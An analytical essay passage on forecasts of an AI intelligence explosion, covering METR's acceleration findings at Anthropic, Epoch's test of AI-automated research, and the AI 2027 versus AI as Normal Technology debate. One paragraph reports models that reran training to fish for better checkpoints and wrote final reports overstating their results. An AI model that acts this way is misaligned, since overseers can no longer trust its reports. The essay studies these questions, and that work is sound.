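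Grace and colleagues also asked about an explosion, describing an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems did nearly all research and development. Slightly more than half of those who answered thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right. In the 2015 survey that Chollet cited, half thought an explosion was at least a serious possibility, so opinion had hardly changed in eight years, although AI had changed enormously.

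The explosion question is about speed, so a researcher could answer "very likely" and still expect no explosion before 2116. Average answers don't show when one person holds both views, or when two people who give the same date disagree completely about what will happen after it.

Fisher and Severini argue that experts differ over AI's future mainly because they hold different philosophical views of technological change. They identify three points of disagreement: whether intelligence can be non-biological, what time frame to use, and what path technology takes over the long term. These correspond closely to possibility, date and speed. There was little direct evidence about speed when they wrote in January 2025. There is now much more, some of it from inside AI companies.

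### Fusion power

Fusion power shows that a technology can be possible and still take much longer than predicted. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, and the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb, in 1952, showed that people could release fusion energy too. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control its release. In 1975 nobody could get more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction than they had put into the fuel.

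In December 2022, an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it delivered to the fuel. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power station working this way would have lost almost all the energy it used. When the members of ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, signed their agreement in 2006, the reactor was due to start in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research is due to begin in 2034.

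Someone who said in 1955 that fusion power was possible but wouldn't arrive by 1975 was right, and wasn't claiming a limit on technology. Seventy years of delay have hardly weakened the case that fusion power is possible, because physicists know the reaction works and can name the problems that held them back, such as keeping a gas stable at a hundred million degrees.

Lack of money also slowed fusion research. In 1976 American government planners drew up several schedules for a demonstration fusion plant. They expected one by about 1990 with the largest budget, and perhaps never with the smallest. Funding later fell below even the smallest budget. The faster schedules were claims about speed, and nobody can say whether they were right because the funding they assumed never came.

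The comparison between fusion and AI has limits. AI companies have had far more money than fusion researchers, so they could not easily blame delays on a lack of funds. Developers can also learn whether an AI system is useful without first building the equivalent of a whole power station.

### How much research each improvement takes

The best-known indirect test of the speed claim estimates the returns to AI research. Suppose *S* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Economists often assume that it improves at the rate

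d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *L*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If human researchers do all the work and their number stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls as *S* rises.

If AI does the research, better software supplies more labour. With an amount of computing power *C*, the labour is *C* × *S*, and the equation becomes

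d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^λ × *S*^(1 + λ − β)

As Ord explains, even with a fixed stock of chips, growth is now faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) use a model of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

So the test is whether λ/β is above 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio from past data, before AI takes over the research. If research labour and efficiency have both grown steadily, the ratio is roughly efficiency's growth rate divided by labour's. If labour doubled every year and efficiency doubled every ten months, the ratio would be 1.2.

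In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that the returns could be high enough for growth to accelerate. They think there may be ways around two further obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the cost of experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with a middle value of 1.2.

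The pace of progress varies widely across that range. Suppose there is no duplication and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. With a ratio of 1.2, each doubling requires about 1.8 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so the work takes 11 per cent less time. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in about 19 months. With a ratio of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and the same rise takes just over six years.

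The evidence for 1.2 is thin. Both papers draw heavily on the same set of estimates, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they don't confirm each other. Most of the record also comes from a time when people did the research. Tadepalli objects that such models treat efficiency as if it were ability, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. Ord, by contrast, thinks the models describe something like a lower bound on what might happen, because they leave out gains in intelligence.

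### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

A company can also compare its current pace with its past pace. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and that AI must plausibly be the reason. Anyone with the right data could check whether the company has met this threshold.

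METR, which measures time horizons, obtained much of that data. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal records of test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

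Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

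METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate examination of the company's August report. The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

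The acceleration surprised people who had thought an explosion was possible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's main estimate is well above that, though some of its alternative methods suggest his forecast was about right. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no change in the underlying pace, but the unreleased models make that harder to believe.

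Cotra estimates how much more productive researchers' labour must have become if the pace of overall progress has doubled. Overall progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms must have more than doubled. She estimates that it is two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find at the faster pace, so her final estimate is that labour must be roughly ten times as productive.

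Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to match, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* describes a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people's impressions reliable. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small.

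Cotra then uses the speed to estimate a date. If the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. She acknowledges that this assumes a lot. METR measured the pace at one company over one year, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Estimating a date also requires assuming that the pace will keep rising, that it will rise on other kinds of work, and that we know how much more progress superintelligence requires. A critic could accept METR's figure of 1.9 and still reject all three assumptions.

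Google DeepMind used its own data and reached a different result. In October it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed the higher score to extra computing power and investment in its organisation.

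The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. But the October report is better evidence about speed than Kavukcuoglu's opinion because it gave measurements.

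### Can AI do the research by itself?

The most dramatic claims about speed apply when AI can do all the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether it can. The test used a training method, recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, had to invent one as good. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor for experiments and no internet access.

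Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the gain was 15 per cent of the human method's, and it apparently came from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Claude Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' final reports made the results sound better than they were.

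Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better, but didn't fully match the human method. This suggests that AI struggles both to think of research ideas and to carry them out. However, the test involved only one human method, which was a successful one. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably also have failed to invent something as good, though nobody has measured how many would.

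*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports two more cases. In each, researchers gave AI agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors judged the results and rejected both.

AI agents do much better when a problem has a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced the faults more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already defined the faults and decided how to measure them, which is often a large part of research.

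METR found a similar gap when it added harder, more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI was still improving exponentially on some tasks but was weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

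The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected this gap. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering tests of the time. That condition has largely been met, but it is still hard to say whether the prediction was right. Anthropic's figures suggest it was, Google DeepMind's suggest it wasn't, and "significantly" is too vague to settle the question.

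The evidence bears on different claims:

| Evidence | Kind of claim it tests | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dates of 2000 and 2021 | Date | A machine can be late and still possible |
| Estimates of returns to research | Speed | They concern growth after AI takes over the research |
| METR's findings at Anthropic | Speed | They compare the pace before and after AI began to help |
| Google DeepMind's steady trend | Speed | It suggests that AI can write most of the code without raising the pace |
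| Failure to match the human training method | Date | Anyone who said AI would do all AI research by October 2026 was wrong |
| Rejection of the two AI-written studies | Date | Open-ended research still needed people in the summer of 2026 |
| Agents' success with ten known faults | Possibility | It is an existence proof that AI can beat experts' ideas on well-defined research problems |

None of the evidence suggests that an explosion is impossible in principle. The failures show what particular models couldn't do in 2026, and their successors may do better.

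### What measurements cannot settle

Even perfect measurements of the current pace would not settle whether growth goes to infinity. Ord points out that this depends on the whole future course of the process, and measurements cover only part of it. Strong growth later can offset weak growth now, and vice versa.

The simple growth equation shows how badly past growth can mislead an observer. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1/2, growth slows from 10 per cent a year to 1 per cent over the first 180 years. An observer who studied that record would conclude that no explosion was coming. If the exponent then changed to 2, perhaps because machines had learned to do some crucial part of the research, ability would go to infinity a hundred years later. An observer could also wrongly predict an explosion if a process that had been accelerating for years stopped accelerating just after the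 last measurement.

Ord still counts measurements as evidence. If ability has been growing with an exponent above 1, we have some reason to expect an explosion, and if the exponent is below 1, we have some reason not to. But measures of intelligence are rough, and when the true exponent is near 1, a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side. The estimates of returns have this problem, because their range extends well to either side of the dividing line.

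His warning applies to forecasts of what growth will eventually do. People can still check a claim about a finite rise, such as three years of progress in one year, as long as the forecaster has said how to measure progress. Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity, so most of the disagreement is about finite rises.

Ord also suggests measuring the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. He thinks governments might require leading companies to report it, particularly for the main stages of training. If it fell from six months to three and then to one, that would be a warning that didn't depend on how anyone defined intelligence.

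## A worked case: AI as Normal Technology and its critics

In April 2025 two groups published opposing forecasts about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan released *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Members of the two groups have since debated in public, published replies to each other and co-written an article.

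Kapoor and Narayanan reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, but they write that they are "not claiming that AI progress—or human progress—will stop", and they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. So in most of their essay, they deny an explosion without claiming any limit on technology, though they do claim limits in their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

### Reasons to expect slow change

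Kapoor and Narayanan separate the invention of AI methods from three later steps: building products, getting people to use them, and adapting organisations and laws to them. They think most of AI's benefits and harms arise in the later steps, each of which has its own speed limit.

Institutions adopt AI most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Kapoor and Narayanan list about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individual people's futures, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and say that most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution is often justified. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

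Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to reorganise their work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

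AI also has to learn some jobs by doing them. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, because better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But developers needed more than two decades because they couldn't put unsafe cars on the roads. New knowledge in medicine or economics may require experiments on people, and Kapoor and Narayanan think societies should not let AI developers expand those experiments quickly.

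In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is the clearest date they give, and it appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the article that members of both groups wrote in November 2025.

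| What Kapoor and Narayanan claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People and institutions adopt AI slowly | Speed |
| AI must learn many jobs through real-world trials | Speed |
| Societies will not, and should not, allow rapid experiments on people | A claim about choices, which affects speed |
| Outside bottlenecks stop recursive self-improvement from leading to superintelligence | Speed, unless the bottlenecks are permanent |
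| People will still outperform AI in many jobs 50 years from now | Date |
| AI cannot do much better than trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people against their own interest | Possibility |

Narayanan has also said what would change his mind about speed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he says it would count against his view if AI that had trained on games went on to do well at open-ended tasks. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also impress him, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. When Cotra asks about outsiders looking inside AI companies and finding staff deferring to AI on a wide range of decisions, he replies that this would substantially change his views. METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026 is a step towards such evidence.

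### The AI Futures Project's reply

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that the keenest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis tools, but in a study he cites, 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their guide that such figures obscure how people use AI. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

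Alexander has a stronger point about AI companies. An intelligence explosion requires those companies to use their own AI for research, which they can do even if hospitals adopt AI slowly. So slow adoption elsewhere is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but a weak reason to expect slow AI research.

He also doubts that learning from the real world has to take decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he thinks self-driving cars took twenty years because AI needs far more data than people do, and future AI may need less. This weakens the argument from self-driving cars, but even a very efficient learner would have to get permission to run drug trials and wait for the results.

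Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. Alexander also expects continuous growth, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the dispute to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect researchers to depend on what people learn from using each new system. The two sides disagree about speed, and neither argument depends on a limit to how far technology can advance.

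### "Somewhere between meaningless and impossible"

In his reply, Alexander also accuses Kapoor and Narayanan of treating superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". This is a fair summary of their words. In their essay, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and in their later guide, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

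But "AI as Normal Technology" makes an unusual comparison, between AI and people who have AI to help them, and says there is no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. The best chess program can't beat a player by much if the player may consult it, because the player can copy its moves. The same is true of any task where people have time to ask the machine and follow its advice. So the claim is close to true by definition, and it allows machines to become far more capable than any person working alone.

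Narayanan's debate with Cotra shows how easily a claim like this can sound like a limit. He says he isn't convinced that some of the capabilities people worry about are "theoretically possible", and gives the example of running a successful company. Success means having an edge over competitors, and if they all have the same AI, it gives none of them an edge. This doesn't limit how good the AI can be, just as having only one winner in a race doesn't limit how fast the runners can go. Cotra replies that human chief executives might have to let AI make all their decisions in order to compete. Narayanan agrees that the world is heading that way but expects it to take decades, so at this point in the debate they are arguing about speed.

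Alexander is less fair when he doubts that AI will "permanently remain this incapable", since Kapoor and Narayanan expect its capabilities to keep growing. He also argues that evolution had no reason to make our ancestors the best possible forecasters, but Kapoor and Narayanan never said it did. They think human ability depends mainly on knowledge and tools, including AI, and keeps improving with them.

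Other readers have also taken the essay to be mainly about speed. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress towards human-level AI over the next few decades, and objects to calling that "normal". *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it.

Alexander's best question is why any limit on ability should lie at the human level, and it is a strong challenge to the part of "AI as Normal Technology" that does claim a limit. He compares putting the limit there to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. He accepts that some errors are unavoidable, but sees no reason to think that people are already close to the minimum. He also uses Garfinkel's parody about supersized machines to answer the objection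 that intelligence has no single scale.

### The prediction about forecasting

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They give no date, and they don't expect more computing power to change the result. They predict this because they think people are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance.

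The Brier score, on which lower is better, makes this precise. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster gives it probability *q*, the forecaster's expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If the probability is 70 per cent, someone who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21. On questions like this one, no machine could beat the person who says 60 per cent by more than 0.01 on average.

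But the probability depends on what information is available. Suppose a new poll would raise the 70 per cent to 90 per cent half the time and lower it to 50 per cent the other half. Seeing the poll would reduce a perfect forecaster's expected score, the error that seemed irreducible, from 0.21 to 0.17 (the average of 0.09 and 0.25). Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and their guide says the irreducible error is not a number "fixed for all time". They claim only that trained people with simple tools can make almost full use of whatever information is available.

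That makes the prediction harder to test. A machine might do better by finding evidence that people had missed, but people could then use that evidence too. If their tools include the machine's forecasts, they can always match it. A fair test has to limit people to the simple tools that the prediction mentions.

Machines have caught up with professional forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie on the scale used by the forecasting website Metaculus. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but was 20 points a year before that. AFP (2026), in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, reported that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open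 to both people and machines, and that no AI had won it before.

These results refute the view that AI would stay well behind professional forecasters, but they don't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. We would expect a tie if both teams were near the limit, but also if the machines were about to overtake the professionals. The Metaculus Cup is slightly better evidence against the prediction, but a single contest involves luck, and beating individual entrants is easier than beating a trained team. If bots lead the professionals by a wide margin over several seasons, the prediction will have failed.

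In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander estimates how much better machines could get. He discusses a 2010 study in which Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film takings. These small margins may mean that the simple models were already near the limit, but Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals beat simple guesses by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 in the sports data.

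He uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then compares forecasting with earlier advances to guess the highest score a machine could reach.

| If the best machines gain as much over the best people as ... | Highest score | Forecast for an event that does happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
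| Prediction markets gained over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The best human team gained over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs gained over the best players | 85 | 62% |

These analogies are rough, but they show that Alexander and his opponents may be closer than they seem. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, yet the AI he describes would improve a typical market forecast by only 4 to 12 percentage points. Whether that means it would "meaningfully outperform" people depends on who is using it. A trader who makes thousands of bets would find the improvement very valuable, while a minister who wants to know whether there will be a war might hardly notice it.

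Even if people are near the limit of forecasting, an intelligence explosion could still happen, because machines don't need to predict elections to design better machines.

### The prediction about persuasion

Kapoor and Narayanan make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. The self-interest condition matters because many studies only ask people whether they have changed their minds, which requires no sacrifice. One set of tests that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss measured whether AI could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any pressure.

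*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a computational problem for people and machines alike, and proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard. Recognising one that somebody else has found is easy. Whoever can search faster therefore has an advantage, and that may well be a machine, so the result doesn't suggest that people are near the limit of persuasion.

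Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People earned money for correct answers on a quiz, while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders also earned money if they succeeded. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for correct or wrong answers, and the quiz takers earned less when it argued for wrong ones.

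So a model that is now well out of date was better than paid people at persuading others to do something that cost them money. The experiment is direct evidence against the prediction, though the prediction could still be true, because the sums were small and the human persuaders were not trained professionals working in teams.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the models it tested were not already at a limit on persuasion. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive about political issues, though changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to act against their interest.

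### What both groups expected

In their joint article, the two groups define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if developers build and deploy it within the next decade, by 2035, the world will not be normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would then have failed.

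The three *AI 2027* participants gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI would have to develop through long contact with the real world. They don't say it is impossible, and they expect AI to automate most intellectual tasks in the long run. They disagree with the *AI 2027* participants mainly about when this will happen and whether progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

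The two groups found it hard to disagree about the next few years. Both thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029, so neither outcome would show which group is right.

They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". In October 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input. That month OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000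 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

As written, the shared expectation failed more than two years early. Someone could argue that AI has yet to discover new science independently, because people had chosen the problems and a mathematician can work without a laboratory or new data. But the joint article makes no exception for mathematics, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a central conjecture in computer science. Most people who read the sentence in 2025 would have taken a machine's refutation of the hypothesis as a counterexample.

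The results do much less damage to Kapoor and Narayanan's reasons for expecting slow progress. They had argued that AI would learn slowly where it needed experiments on people or organisations, and a proof needs no such experiments. A drug that AI discovered and tested without human direction would be much stronger evidence against them. Still, both groups underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries, which is more awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan because they expect slower progress. The *AI 2027* group had said that they only barely agreed with this part of the article.

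### What a speculative risk is worth

The groups also disagree about what to do if catastrophe is possible but nobody knows how likely it is. Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research might settle whether it is. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit the Earth or not, and further measurements settled the question. They think nuclear war is different because its risk depends on events that nobody can know in advance. They class catastrophe from AI that acts against its developers' intentions as speculative, like the asteroid.

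Alexander replies that the difference is only one of degree. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, and unknown facts, such as a leader's plans, could settle that question too. He adds that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth of Covid-19 and people who thought a global disaster was unlikely because such disasters are rare. Alexander thinks the second group treated uncertainty as a reason to act as if they were safe.

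Astronomers kept watching the asteroid because the risk might have been real, which supports Alexander in one respect. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend ignoring speculative risks. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty and build resilience, meaning defences that help against many kinds of harm. They also support early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They object to using made-up probabilities to justify expensive restrictions.

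Whether a disagreement about probabilities affects a decision can depend on how much the precaution costs. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost £10 trillion. It is worth the money if that chance is above 0.02 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, and expert forecasters gave 0.38 per cent. If those were the chances of this disaster, both groups should pay for the precaution. If it cost £100 billion, the chance would have to be above 2 per cent, so only the AI experts should pay.

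We can't tell which side of either threshold we are on just from knowing that a disaster is possible. Narayanan points out that aliens might also land tomorrow without warning, and nobody thinks that justifies costly preparations. Precautions can also create risks. He and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and weaken society's defences. In a May 2026 essay, they ask for stronger justification when governments restrict people who haven't caused harm, act before there is evidence of harm, or bypass normal procedures.

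The groups also differ over whether early preparation would work. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories, but not for electricity or computers. A reviewer in Jotwell, a law journal, takes them to mean that safety laws written now would address the wrong problems. Alexander answers that people often regret not acting decades earlier, as with climate change and antibiotic resistance, so some cheap precautions can be worth taking today against a danger 50 years away.

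The groups largely agree on modest precautions. In their joint article, they call for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also ask governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, although two of the article's authors don't expect one.
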